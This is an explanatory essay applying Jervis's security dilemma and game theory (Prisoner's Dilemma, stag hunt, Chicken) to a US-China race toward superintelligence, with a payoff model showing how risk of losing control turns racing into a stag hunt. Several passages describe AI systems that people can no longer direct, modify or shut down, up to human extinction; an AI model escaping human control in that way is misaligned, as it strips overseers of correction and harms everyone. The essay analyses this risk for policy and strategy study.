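# The security-dilemma variables that turn an AI arms race into a stag hunt

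## What is a security dilemma, and what makes a race a stag hunt?

A security dilemma is a situation in which the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. If one government buys warships to protect itself, its neighbour may see a growing threat and buy more too, and both can end up poorer and in greater danger, even if neither wanted anything the other had. The idea comes from the study of war and arms control, and it has entered debates about artificial intelligence because the United States and China are both trying to build very powerful AI systems and each has reason to fear what the other would do with a lead. Whether two rivals can both hold back depends largely on how each ranks the possible outcomes. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study choices whose results depend on what others choose, sort those rankings into a few types.

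In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) traced the problem to the lack of any authority above states that could make and enforce rules. People can put bars on their windows or move to a safer street without alarming anyone but burglars, but states have few ways to protect themselves that alarm only aggressors.

In Jervis's naval example, Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet of that size could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies. When Germany began building a powerful navy before the First World War, the British objected that it could only be an offensive weapon aimed at them. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas for the British "no naval victory could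 bring us any nearer to Berlin". Jervis agrees that the German navy was an anti-British instrument, but he adds that the Germans knew their colonies and trade would be at Britain's mercy in any quarrel. The British navy was therefore an instrument of coercion too, whether or not the British intended it to be.

Good intentions do not remove the dilemma, because the neighbour has to plan for what the fleet could do, whatever it was built for. Leaders can also see a security dilemma where there isn't one. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of their beliefs about what had caused the First World War. Jervis counts this among the harms of being too alert to the dilemma.

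### The stag hunt and the four payoffs

Jervis opened his article with a hunting story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. In Rousseau's version, early humans hunting a deer each knew he had to keep to his post, but if a hare passed within reach of one of them, he went after it and worried very little about his companions' loss. Rousseau used the story to show that these people lacked foresight and gave no thought even to the next day.

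The version now used in international politics keeps the stag and the rabbit but changes why a hunter might chase the rabbit. Every hunter can think ahead and would rather have a share of the stag than a rabbit, but he may still go after the rabbit if he doubts the others. One of them might not understand the situation, might lose his self-control when a rabbit runs by, or might himself distrust a third hunter. Voicing the doubt makes things worse, because a hunter who learns that the others suspect him has a new reason to suspect them.

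With two players and two choices there are four outcomes. In the AI case the choices are to *restrain*, which means holding back from building the most dangerous systems, and to *race*, which means building them as fast as possible. Game theorists say "cooperate" and "defect", hence the letters C and D. A state's own move comes first:

- CC: both restrain.
- DD: both race.
- DC: the state races alone and exploits its rival's restraint.
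- CD: the state restrains alone and its rival exploits it.

Officials sometimes reason in these terms. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Britain and Russia competed. If Britain built a line to Seistan and Russia did nothing, Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost (DC). If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off (CD). If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted a good deal of money (DD), but that was still better than letting Russia build alone. Nicholson concluded that Britain should build.

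Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, an omission that Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. The omission also leaves the type of game unclear. On Nicholson's own reasoning, neither side building (CC) was better than both building (DD), since it would have left both countries where they were and saved the money. Whether CC was also better than building alone (DC) depended on whether the defensive advantage was worth the price of the track. That comparison distinguishes a stag hunt, where CC is better than DC, from a prisoner's dilemma, where DC is better, and these are the two most important games in this subject.

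### The Prisoner's Dilemma, the stag hunt and their equilibria

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player ranks the outcomes DC, CC, DD, CD, from best to worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) credits the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who had two colleagues at the RAND Corporation play it a hundred times in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of the prisoners. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the first goes free and the second gets a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if neither does, both get token sentences. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both prefer joint silence to joint confession.

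Here is the same game with a state and its rival in place of the prisoners. Each cell gives the state's ranking of the outcome, then its rival's, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt differs only in that each side prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, so the order is CC, DC, DD, CD.

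| Stag hunt | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **State races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

To predict the outcome in such a table, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player could gain by changing its own choice while the other's stays the same. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either side could move from rank 3 to rank 4 by racing. The cells where one side races and the other restrains are not equilibria either, because the restrained side could move from rank 1 to rank 2 by racing as well. If both sides race, a side that switched to restraint alone would fall from rank 2 to rank 1, so mutual racing is the game's only equilibrium.

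In the stag hunt, mutual restraint is an equilibrium because a side that abandoned it would drop from 4 to 3. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, as before, because a side that restrained alone would drop from 2 to 1. The two outcomes in which only one side races are unstable, because each side would do better by switching to match the other.

An agreement has to do different things in the two games. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise of restraint fails even between states that trust each other completely, because each would race if it expected the other to keep its word. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for cheating or the prospect of many more rounds. In a stag hunt, a state that is sure of its rival's restraint has no wish to cheat, so the agreement needs to provide that assurance. (Some authors call the game an assurance game or a trust dilemma.)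 Without it, a government that wants above all to avoid its worst outcome will race in a stag hunt too.

People easily confuse the Prisoner's Dilemma with the stag hunt. A set of lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare gives the Cold War arms race as an example of the Prisoner's Dilemma because neither superpower could be sure the other wasn't building weapons. But uncertainty is a reason to arm in a stag hunt, not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side would build even if it knew the other had stopped.

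### How one swap turns one game into another

A state deciding whether to race makes two comparisons. If its rival holds back, it compares holding back too (CC) with racing alone (DC). If its rival races, it compares racing too (DD) with holding back alone (CD). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, racing is better in both cases. Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, uses a map of all two-player, two-choice games to show what happens when these preferences reverse. Reversing the first swaps the top two payoffs and produces a stag hunt, while reversing the second swaps the bottom two and produces Chicken. Reversing both produces Harmony, which Bruns calls Concord. Swapping only the middle two payoffs, CC and DD, produces Deadlock, in which racing is still better in both cases but the state now prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint.

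| Game | Order, best to worst | Swap from the Prisoner's Dilemma | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | DC, CC, DD, CD | none | both race |
| Stag hunt | CC, DC, DD, CD | DC with CC | both restrain; both race |
| Chicken | DC, CC, CD, DD | DD with CD | one races, the other restrains |
| Harmony | CC, DC, CD, DD | both of the above | both restrain |
| Deadlock | DC, DD, CC, CD | CC with DD | both race |

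Chicken takes its name from two drivers heading straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Mutual racing is the worst result for both, so each tries to convince the other that it will not back down. Jervis lists common tactics for doing this, including committing oneself in advance and pretending not to understand the situation. In Harmony, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does, so there is nothing to negotiate. In Deadlock, both sides race and prefer that to mutual restraint, so diplomacy has little chance of stopping them.

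The term "stag hunt" also covers a ranking not shown in its row of the table. Each player must rank CC first and CD last, but DC and DD can come in either order because CC and DD remain equilibria both ways.

Nuclear rivalry can be a Prisoner's Dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on which choice is being studied. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, assigns simple payoffs to two choices. The first is whether to *build* the bomb, which costs 1 and lets a state that has it alone take 2 from its rival. A state gets 1 if it builds alone, 0 if nobody builds, −1 if both build, and −2 if only its rival builds. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The second choice is whether to *use* the bomb when each side can retaliate but a first strike would destroy part of the other's arsenal. A state gets 0 for peace, −2 for striking first because of the retaliation, −4 if both attack,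 and −5 if only its rival launches a first strike. This is a stag hunt, because the harm to a state that strikes first is enough to push the payoff for defecting alone (DC) below the payoff for mutual cooperation (CC).

The top two payoffs can also swap in only one side's ranking. If a state comes to prefer mutual restraint to racing alone but its rival still has Prisoner's Dilemma preferences, the rival will race whatever the state does. A state that knows its rival's ranking can predict this, and it will race too because it would rather race than be exploited. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this asymmetric case as a dilemma in its own right, with the same bad outcome as the ordinary one. Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium only when the top two payoffs swap for both sides.

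### The race to powerful AI

The AI race in late 2026 centres on the governments of the United States and China, the pair that Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) concentrates on. Companies do most of the building, and firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also race one another. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for seeing a Prisoner's Dilemma here in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thinks superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. With AI, a lead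 of only months might be decisive. He argues that any government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will therefore also see what it could win, and that a treaty would fail because "breakout", a secret dash to superintelligence by one party, is too easy and too tempting.

Aschenbrenner thinks some arms control can work. He argues that the agreements of the 1980s held because they left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a cheater could not have overturned the balance with a crash programme. Disarmament to very low levels, or during rapid technical change, lacks that margin of safety. The prospect of later rounds, the usual escape from a Prisoner's Dilemma, would also help little if the first round settles who dominates for good. He instead proposes that a coalition of democracies build a lead of perhaps two years, use part of it to work on safety, and offer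 China a deal once it is clear who will win.

Unlike in the race at Seistan, a state in an AI race may be unable to control what it builds. Official definitions of *loss of control* vary, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two of them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report adds that there is no clear path to regaining control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research sort the possibilities by severity and persistence. "Deviations" do some harm but are fairly easy to contain, "bounded" losses of control do great damage and are hard but possible to contain, and a "strict" loss of control means human extinction. A deviation would hardly change how a government ranks war, peace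 and defeat. The loss of control that matters for a race between states is one in which people can no longer constrain or correct a powerful AI system, and the harm falls on its builder and everyone else.

That possibility bears directly on the breakout argument. Aschenbrenner argues that a treaty would collapse because states have an incentive to race ahead and fear that others will act on the same incentive. The fear is just as strong in a stag hunt, where it keeps states racing once they all are, but it doesn't upset mutual restraint between states that are sure of each other. Only the incentive makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it exists only if a state is better off breaking out alone than it would be if nobody did. Aschenbrenner himself expects "extreme safety risks" on the way to superintelligence, and a state that broke out alone would still face them.

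## Which quantities did Jervis say decide whether rivals can cooperate?

The order of the four payoffs shows which game two states are playing, but not how hard they will find it to cooperate. A stag hunt in which a state risks the price of a railway is much easier than one in which it risks conquest. Much of Jervis's article is therefore about the size of the payoffs. He argued that cooperation becomes more likely when:

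- mutual restraint brings larger gains (CC);
- a state loses less by restraining alone (CD);
- a state gains less by exploiting its rival's restraint (DC);
- mutual racing costs more (DD);
- each side has more reason to expect restraint from the other.

The list applies to a stag hunt and to a Prisoner's Dilemma that the same players repeat indefinitely, but not to a Prisoner's Dilemma played once.

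### The cost of being exploited

Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A hunter who will starve if he doesn't eat that day will probably chase the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions, because he can't survive being wrong about them even once. He is even more likely to chase it if he knows they are starving too.

Jervis says one of the main reasons international life isn't more violent is that states are harder to destroy than people. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before responding, so it needs fewer arms in peacetime and alarms its neighbours less. American officials disagreed about how vulnerable the United States was when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the American margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet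 lead, while supporters thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Aschenbrenner makes the same kind of claim as the supporters when he argues that a lead of months in superintelligence could be decisive.

After the Napoleonic Wars, Austria had to threaten or harm other states to protect itself, but Britain did not. Britain was an island with stable politics, so it could ignore small wars on the Continent and wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear before stopping him. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would already be in grave danger by then. Its leading statesman, Metternich, therefore claimed a right to intervene in the internal affairs of smaller states, a claim the British rejected.

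Reducing the harm from being exploited can change behaviour even if nobody uses the protection. Jervis's example is white-ruled Rhodesia in the 1970s. Under one proposal, whites who left would receive fair payment for their property, and Jervis argued that this would make them more likely to stay. He assumed they were all willing to stay if most of the others did. But in a mass exodus, the last to leave would get the least for their property and have the most trouble finding a country to take them. If fair payment were guaranteed, they would not need to rush to leave before the others.

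Leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. After the First World War, France saw Germany as a greater threat than Britain did and was willing to give up more for security, so it kept a larger army and reacted quickly to German assertiveness. Jervis doesn't conclude that either country sought the right amount of security. High demands for security can start an arms race that nobody wanted, while low demands can leave a state poorly armed against a real aggressor.

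### The cost of a breakdown, and Chicken

A state that reacts at once to every increase in its rival's arms gives up some of the gains from cooperation and makes needless arms races and wars more likely. The more it stands to lose, the more reason it has to wait for clear evidence before reacting. When Ethiopia asked for a guarantee that the neighbouring Territory of the Afars and Issas, now Djibouti, would not join a hostile alliance after independence, a spokesman for the territory answered that Ethiopia already had one, the railway between them, which brought the territory revenue it couldn't do without. But Jervis did not think trade was usually enough to prevent war; the United States, for example, was Japan's most important trading partner before the Second World War.

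In what Jervis called the "best situation", a state loses little if its rival cheats on an agreement but loses a lot in the long run if cooperation collapses. It can safely trust others, and they can see that it has a strong reason to keep its word. But a state that is safe because it is far stronger than everyone else would lose little from a breakdown, so its neighbours have little leverage over it and are likely to arm.

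The harm from a breakdown can also be too great. Jervis warned that if mutual racing becomes worse for both sides than being exploited, the game shifts to Chicken, and each side can try to win by threatening not to back down. Large gains from cooperation also make such threats possible. For example, Charles de Gaulle successfully threatened to break up the Common Market unless France's partners accepted his wishes.

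Jervis's best situation is close to this danger. If being cheated does a state little harm and a breakdown does it a lot, the state may prefer being cheated. That preference turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into Chicken but a stag hunt into Harmony. The two original games differ in whether the state would rather exploit its rival than cooperate with it, so high losses from a breakdown are much safer when the state has little to gain from exploitation.

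### The gains from exploitation, and what each side expects

Jervis gives several reasons why a state may gain little from exploiting another. More arms may not win it any territory, and the territory it does win may lack raw materials, be expensive to garrison or hold people it can't easily absorb. Victory can upset politics at home. It can also frighten other states, as Bismarck found after 1871, when distrust from his earlier wars made it harder to get the other powers to help him preserve the status quo. In Jervis's examples, the harm to the victor comes from how people respond to the conquest, and none involves a weapon that the victor might lose control of.

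Even with favourable payoffs, a state has to estimate how likely its rival is to cooperate, and it can improve the odds by making its rival safer. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts argued that both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better. A state can also reassure its rival directly. When Khrushchev said he was willing to withdraw his missiles from Cuba, he also told Kennedy he understood that the Soviet Union could not successfully attack the United States, so the Americans had no reason to strike first.

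Inspection can also help, and so can dividing one large exchange into many small ones. Each side can then see whether the other has kept its word before taking the next step, and neither gains or loses much from a single betrayal. But even sincere leaders can't bind themselves or their successors, so a state that trusts its rival today still has to worry about the rival's later governments.

Leaders also misjudge how they look to others. When the US Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson compared any nation that felt threatened by it to the guilty in the Bible, who flee when nobody is chasing them. A government that thinks this way takes a rival's fear as proof of aggression, which gives it a reason to arm further.

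### Whether attack or defence has the advantage

Jervis argued that two further variables determine how far one state's safety comes at its neighbours' expense. The quantities above do not affect this. The *offense-defense balance* is how easy it is to attack and take territory compared with protecting and holding it. *Offense-defense differentiation* is whether an observer can tell the means of defence from the means of attack.

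Jervis divided the offence-defence balance into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. This matters most for arms races. Suppose fifty cents of defence offsets a dollar of attack. If one side spends an extra $100 million, the other can restore its safety with $50 million. Even if the first side treats that as a new threat, it needs only $25 million to respond, and the two sides' total extra spending levels off at about $200 million. But if it takes two dollars to offset one, the other side must answer the first $100 million with $200 million, the first side must then spend $400 million, and each response keeps doubling until one side runs out of money.

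The second question is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces both sides already have. The answer matters most in a crisis. If striking first brings a large advantage, even a government that only fears war has a reason to start one. Bismarck described preventive war as suicide from fear of death, but he also said that no government that regarded war as inevitable would let the enemy choose the moment.

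European leaders before 1914 believed attack had the advantage, because Bismarck's wars had been quick, fairly cheap and decisive. They recruited allies in advance, reacted sharply to each other's military budgets and expected the next war to be short. Once war seemed likely, each side thought whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation. But when war came, trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage. If the armies had known this beforehand, Jervis wrote, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. The navies did know that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications made it impractical to attack a fleet in port, so at the start of the war each prepared to defend itself.

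Defence had dominated in the First World War, and for the next twenty years Britain and France expected this to continue, so they thought it safe to adopt a less threatening military posture. Both sides could have felt secure if Germany had been content with its borders, but it wasn't, and it spent its money and attention on finding a way past strong defences.

Geography and technology largely set the balance between offense and defense, but governments can sometimes change it by agreement. Under the Washington naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan could then defeat the American fleet only near Japan's home islands, and the American fleet would have to cross the ocean without protected bases to attack Japan. The Philippines remained exposed, but each country gave the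 other much of the security it wanted.

### Why nuclear deterrence counts as defence, and city defences as attack

With nuclear weapons, the answers to both of Jervis's questions are the same as they would be if defence had the advantage. Neither superpower could stop the other's missiles, which might seem to favour attack, but Jervis called the result "a triumph not of the offense, but of deterrence". Attack makes no sense if the victim will still have enough weapons to destroy the attacker, an ability that strategists call second-strike capability. Both sides can have it at once, and it is fairly cheap. Jervis estimated that the United States spent less than one per cent of its national product on deterring a direct attack. If one side spent heavily on trying to destroy the other's missiles on the ground, the other could cancel the effort by spending much less on protecting them. Neither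 side gained by striking first in a crisis.

This kind of safety depends on each side's cities remaining exposed. A state that could protect its own population, whether by shooting down missiles or by destroying them before launch, could attack or threaten its rival without fearing retaliation. Jervis concluded that, where deterrence keeps the peace, "offensive weapons are those that provide defense". This was one reason for the agreements limiting anti-ballistic missile systems. It also explains why some arms controllers opposed missile defences around cities, which weaken the rival's ability to retaliate, but favoured them around missile fields, where they preserve the defending state's own ability to do so. Anyone proposing a purely defensive AI system would need to ask whether it is more like a defence of cities or a defence of missile fields.

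Jervis also preferred missiles on submarines to missiles on land. A land-based missile could destroy a city in retaliation or destroy the other side's missiles in a first strike, so a rival couldn't tell what it was for. Submarine missiles in the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and they were not the main weapon against other submarines, so each side could build as many as it liked without forcing the other to respond. But Jervis noted that navies also hunt submarines to protect merchant shipping, and the same equipment might threaten the rival's ability to retaliate.

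### The four worlds

If states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones, those that only want to keep what they have can recognise each other. They also get warning when another state starts preparing an attack, and they can agree to ban the weapons most useful for attacking. Jervis combined this variable with the offense-defense balance to describe four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
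|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states have to behave like aggressors. Close to Europe before 1914. | A security dilemma exists, but both sides can be fairly safe. Close to most of history. |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and states must watch for warning signs. An example would be missile submarines facing very effective submarine hunters. | Doubly stable: aggressors reveal themselves and have little chance of success. An example would be missile submarines that nobody could find. |

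European leaders before 1914 behaved as if they lived in the most dangerous of the worlds Jervis described, but he thought they could have had the safest one if they had understood the weapons they already owned. Misunderstanding can also make rivals safer. In the 1950s both superpowers relied on vulnerable bombers, and Jervis thought the decade would have been more dangerous if leaders had realised how much they stood to gain by striking first.

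### Disputes over measurement and evidence

Political scientists have since built a large literature, offense-defense theory, on the idea that conflict is more likely when attack has the advantage. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) proposed ten ways in which easy conquest leads to war and tested his claims on Europe and the United States since 1789 and on ancient China. He concluded that the theory was good and had a wide range of uses.

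*Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones, 2001) reviews several objections, including that nobody can define the offense-defense balance clearly enough to measure it. Jack Levy criticised earlier definitions on similar grounds in 1984. Jervis himself could not say whether offense or defense had the advantage in conventional war at the time he was writing. Early studies of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war suggested that $20,000 missiles could defeat $500,000 tanks, but later studies cast doubt on this.

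Van Evera treats the balance as the feasibility of conquest, which includes military doctrine, domestic politics and diplomacy as well as technology and geography. Critics replied that this was too much to measure and made his main prediction circular. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) used a narrower definition, similar to Jervis's dollar test, that compares the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the defender's forces. If the defender has spent $1 billion and the attacker would need to spend $3 billion, the ratio is three to one and defence has the advantage. They argued that critics had exaggerated how hard the balance is to measure.

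Several critics challenged both articles in *Taking Offense at Offense Defense Theory*, an exchange of letters (Glaser, Goddard and colleagues, 1998). According to Lynn-Jones, one complaint was that the cost ratio confuses the offense-defense balance with power and military skill. The ratio avoids the charge of circularity because an analyst can estimate it without knowing whether a war broke out, but the estimate depends on forecasting a hypothetical battle. Lynn-Jones suggested that scholars stop looking for a single balance and accept that there may be different ones for the whole world, a region or a pair of states.

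Another objection is that hardly any weapon is purely defensive. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis accepted much of this. Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit planes that come within range, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Hitler built fortifications, which his foreign minister reportedly expected to stop France from aiding central Europe. But Jervis argued that some weapons are still much more useful for one purpose than the other. A fixed gun or a fort can't occupy a neighbour's territory, while heavy mobile artillery is especially valuable for breaking through defences.

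Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, added that even a state that wants only security may buy offensive weapons to protect allies, recover lost territory, or deter an attack by threatening to counterattack. Offensive weapons are therefore weak evidence of aggressive aims unless an observer can rule out these other reasons.

The historical evidence is a more serious problem for the theory. James Fearon examined it in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), a paper he first presented in 1995. Glaser reports that Fearon argued the frequency of war over broad historical periods contradicts the standard predictions. Lynn-Jones cites other failed tests and notes that the political scientist Dan Reiter wanted to abandon the theory. Its defenders can answer that leaders act on the balance they perceive, as they did in 1914. But this makes the theory much harder to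 use for prediction, because it is often easier to work out what leaders believed after a war than before it.

A newer model suggests that making attack harder might not always help. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a 2024 paper by Robert Trager and his co-authors, models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace cheaply. They do worse when attack has a large advantage, because war is likely, and worst somewhere in between. A small shift towards defence could therefore leave both states worse off if attack started with a very large advantage.

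Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, rejects the theory more completely. He argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If he is right, a better balance would not end a rivalry between two great powers. But he accepts that they compete more intensely at some times than at others, so the balance could still affect how dangerous the competition becomes.

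### Greedy states and frightened ones

Jervis mostly analysed states that want to keep what they have. Glaser calls a state greedy if it wants to expand for reasons other than security. Randall Schweller argued in 1996 that there is no security dilemma when a greedy state exists, which would mean its neighbours are arming against a real danger.

Glaser replied that a state can be both greedy and insecure. A neighbour's restraint may make such a state less dangerous, because easing its fear could matter more than the neighbour's loss of military strength. One-sided concessions are sure to be a mistake only when the greedy state already feels safe. States can also compete when neither is greedy, as long as each is unsure of the other's motives. Even certainty about motives might not be enough to prevent competition, because a state that wants only security may still attack if it is frightened.

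The right policy therefore depends on whether the rival is greedy or insecure, which is easy to misjudge. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, applied this distinction to American policy towards China and Russia. If they are greedy, the standard advice is for the United States to strengthen its military advantages and make its resolve clear. If they are insecure, American leaders also have to consider whether these measures will make China and Russia more afraid.

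A state that wants only security normally has the preferences of a stag hunt. Glaser points out that if it faces a greedy rival, its preferences become those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because expansion could make it safer. Some game theorists told him that a state's payoffs shouldn't depend on its opponent's type. He agreed that a better model would need several rounds, so that a state could gain by weakening its rival now because of what that rival might do later.

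## Which of these quantities does the risk of losing control of AI change?

In Jervis's examples, other people's responses to conquest may keep it from benefiting the conqueror. An AI system that its builder can't control could ruin the winner of a race even if every other government accepted the result. The simplest model of how this risk changes the game is in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the August 2026 essay that treats building the bomb as a Prisoner's Dilemma and using it as a stag hunt.

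The paper responds to the claim that nobody can leave the AI race because whoever leaves will lose. Hunter Ash, who makes this claim, argued in a 2026 tweet that nuclear deterrence works because a country can build nuclear weapons without using them. If superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics think, he argued, building it is the same act as "firing" it. A country that held back would then have no way to retaliate against a rival that secretly built superintelligence and kept control of it. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%".

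The essay credits several earlier writers, including Katja Grace, who has long argued that AI is not clearly an arms race. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor.

### The four payoffs

The model has four quantities. G is what a state gains if it wins the race and keeps control of its AI, and L is what it loses if its rival wins and keeps control. H is the harm to each side if the winner loses control, and q is the probability that this happens. The essay also assumes that the first superintelligence decides the outcome, because it can defeat any later system or stop anyone from building one, so only the winner's control matters.

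- **CC (both restrain).** Nobody builds anything and nothing changes, so the payoff is 0.
- **DC (the state races alone).** It is sure to win. It gains G if it keeps control and suffers H if it doesn't, which gives (1 − q)G − qH.
- **CD (the state restrains alone).** Its rival is sure to win. The state loses L if the rival keeps control and suffers H if the rival doesn't, which gives −(1 − q)L − qH.
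- **DD (both race).** Each has an equal chance of winning, so if the winner keeps control the state can expect the average of G and −L. The payoff is (1 − q)(G − L)/2 − qH.

The essay treats losing as just as bad as winning is good, so suppose G and L are both 1. Suppose also that H is 9, which makes losing control nine times as bad as winning is good. The table shows how the game changes as q rises.

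| Chance of losing control (q) | CC | DC | DD | CD | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 | Between Deadlock and Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 5% | 0 | 0.50 | −0.45 | −1.40 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | −0.90 | −1.80 | Between Prisoner's Dilemma and stag hunt |
| 12% | 0 | −0.20 | −1.08 | −1.96 | Stag hunt |
| 20% | 0 | −1.00 | −1.80 | −2.60 | Stag hunt |

The arms race turns into a stag hunt when racing alone stops being better than mutual restraint. Racing alone is better as long as (1 − q)G > qH, or equivalently, q < G/(G + H). If G is 1 and H is 9, the threshold for q is 10%.

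| How bad losing control is, compared with how good winning is | Risk above which racing alone stops paying |
|---|---|
| Equally | 50% |
| 3 times | 25% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 19 times | 5% |
| 99 times | 1% |

Ash's figure of more than 50% is therefore right only for a government that values victory at least as highly as it fears losing control. The essay calls a ratio of nine fairly conservative, since people who lost control would no longer decide their own future and would probably go extinct. It also calls a ratio of 99 plausible.

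The formula doesn't determine which ratio is right, because nobody can measure G and H separately, in dollars or lives. Saying that a government thinks losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good just means that it would refuse to race alone at any risk above 10%, so the 10% is not a finding about governments. The algebra is more useful for showing which considerations affect the choice at all. The threshold does not depend on L, the consideration that dominates public argument about the race.

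### Why the fear of losing drops out

A rival that restrains can't win, so the state can't be defeated by it, whether or not the state itself races. Even a government that thinks defeat is a hundred times as bad as victory is good would therefore prefer mutual restraint to racing alone whenever q is above G/(G + H), so fear of losing the race cannot by itself turn a stag hunt back into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

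Ash's secret builder doesn't contradict this, because a rival that builds in secret is racing. The danger it poses gives a state reason to check what its rival is doing, and the size of L affects how confident the state needs to be before it restrains itself.

For the same reason, the odds of winning a mutual race don't affect the point at which a state stops wanting to race alone. Suppose one state has a 70% chance of winning a mutual race. With the same values for G, L and H, it would prefer that race to mutual restraint as long as q was below about 4.3%, so its preferences would be those of Deadlock. Its weaker rival would prefer mutual restraint. But both would stop wanting to race alone when q reached the same 10%.

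All this assumes that restraint means nobody builds superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) defines a pause differently. In its model, two states that pause both put safety first, and one of them still wins the race, but safely. A state can then lose to a rival that keeps its word, and the winner's advantage does affect whether pausing is worthwhile.

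The same change can be made in the essay's model by assuming that two restrained states have equal chances of eventually winning safely, and that a state that breaks away is sure to win. The threshold becomes (G + L)/[2(G + H)]. If G and L are both 1 and H is 9, it is still 10%, but if L is 5, it rises to 30%. A government that feared defeat that much would be back in a Prisoner's Dilemma at a risk of 20%. An agreement not to build therefore removes the fear of losing for as long as both sides comply, but an agreement to build slowly does not.

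### What the risk leaves alone

A state whose rival is already racing compares racing too (DD) with holding back (CD). Both payoffs include the same expected harm, qH, so the difference between them is (1 − q)(G + L)/2, which is positive unless loss of control is certain. The state may lose everything either way, but racing gives it a chance of winning if the winner keeps control of its AI.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds a similar cancellation in a model of a race already under way and concludes that even an enormous shared catastrophe would not deter the racers. The same holds in the essay's model for a state that expects its rival to race. But the catastrophe does deter a state that expects restraint, because the harm then counts only against racing.

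The risk also changes the size of the payoffs. With G and L at 1 and H at 9, each extra percentage point of q lowers DC by 0.10, DD by 0.09 and CD by 0.08, and does not change CC. By Jervis's reasoning, the lower DC and DD favour cooperation, but the lower CD makes being exploited worse, and he thought the fear of exploitation mattered most.

The last change does less damage than it might seem to. A state's loss from restraining alone rather than also racing falls from 1 when there is no risk to 0.88 when the risk is 12%. Although the risk makes a racing rival more dangerous, it also makes racing in response slightly less effective as protection.

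The risk doesn't change the offense-defense balance between the two states. G and L already include how far a lead in AI would let one state overpower the other. A greater chance that the winner loses control doesn't make missiles easier to shoot down or computer networks easier to protect, and it doesn't help an observer tell a defensive project from an offensive one.

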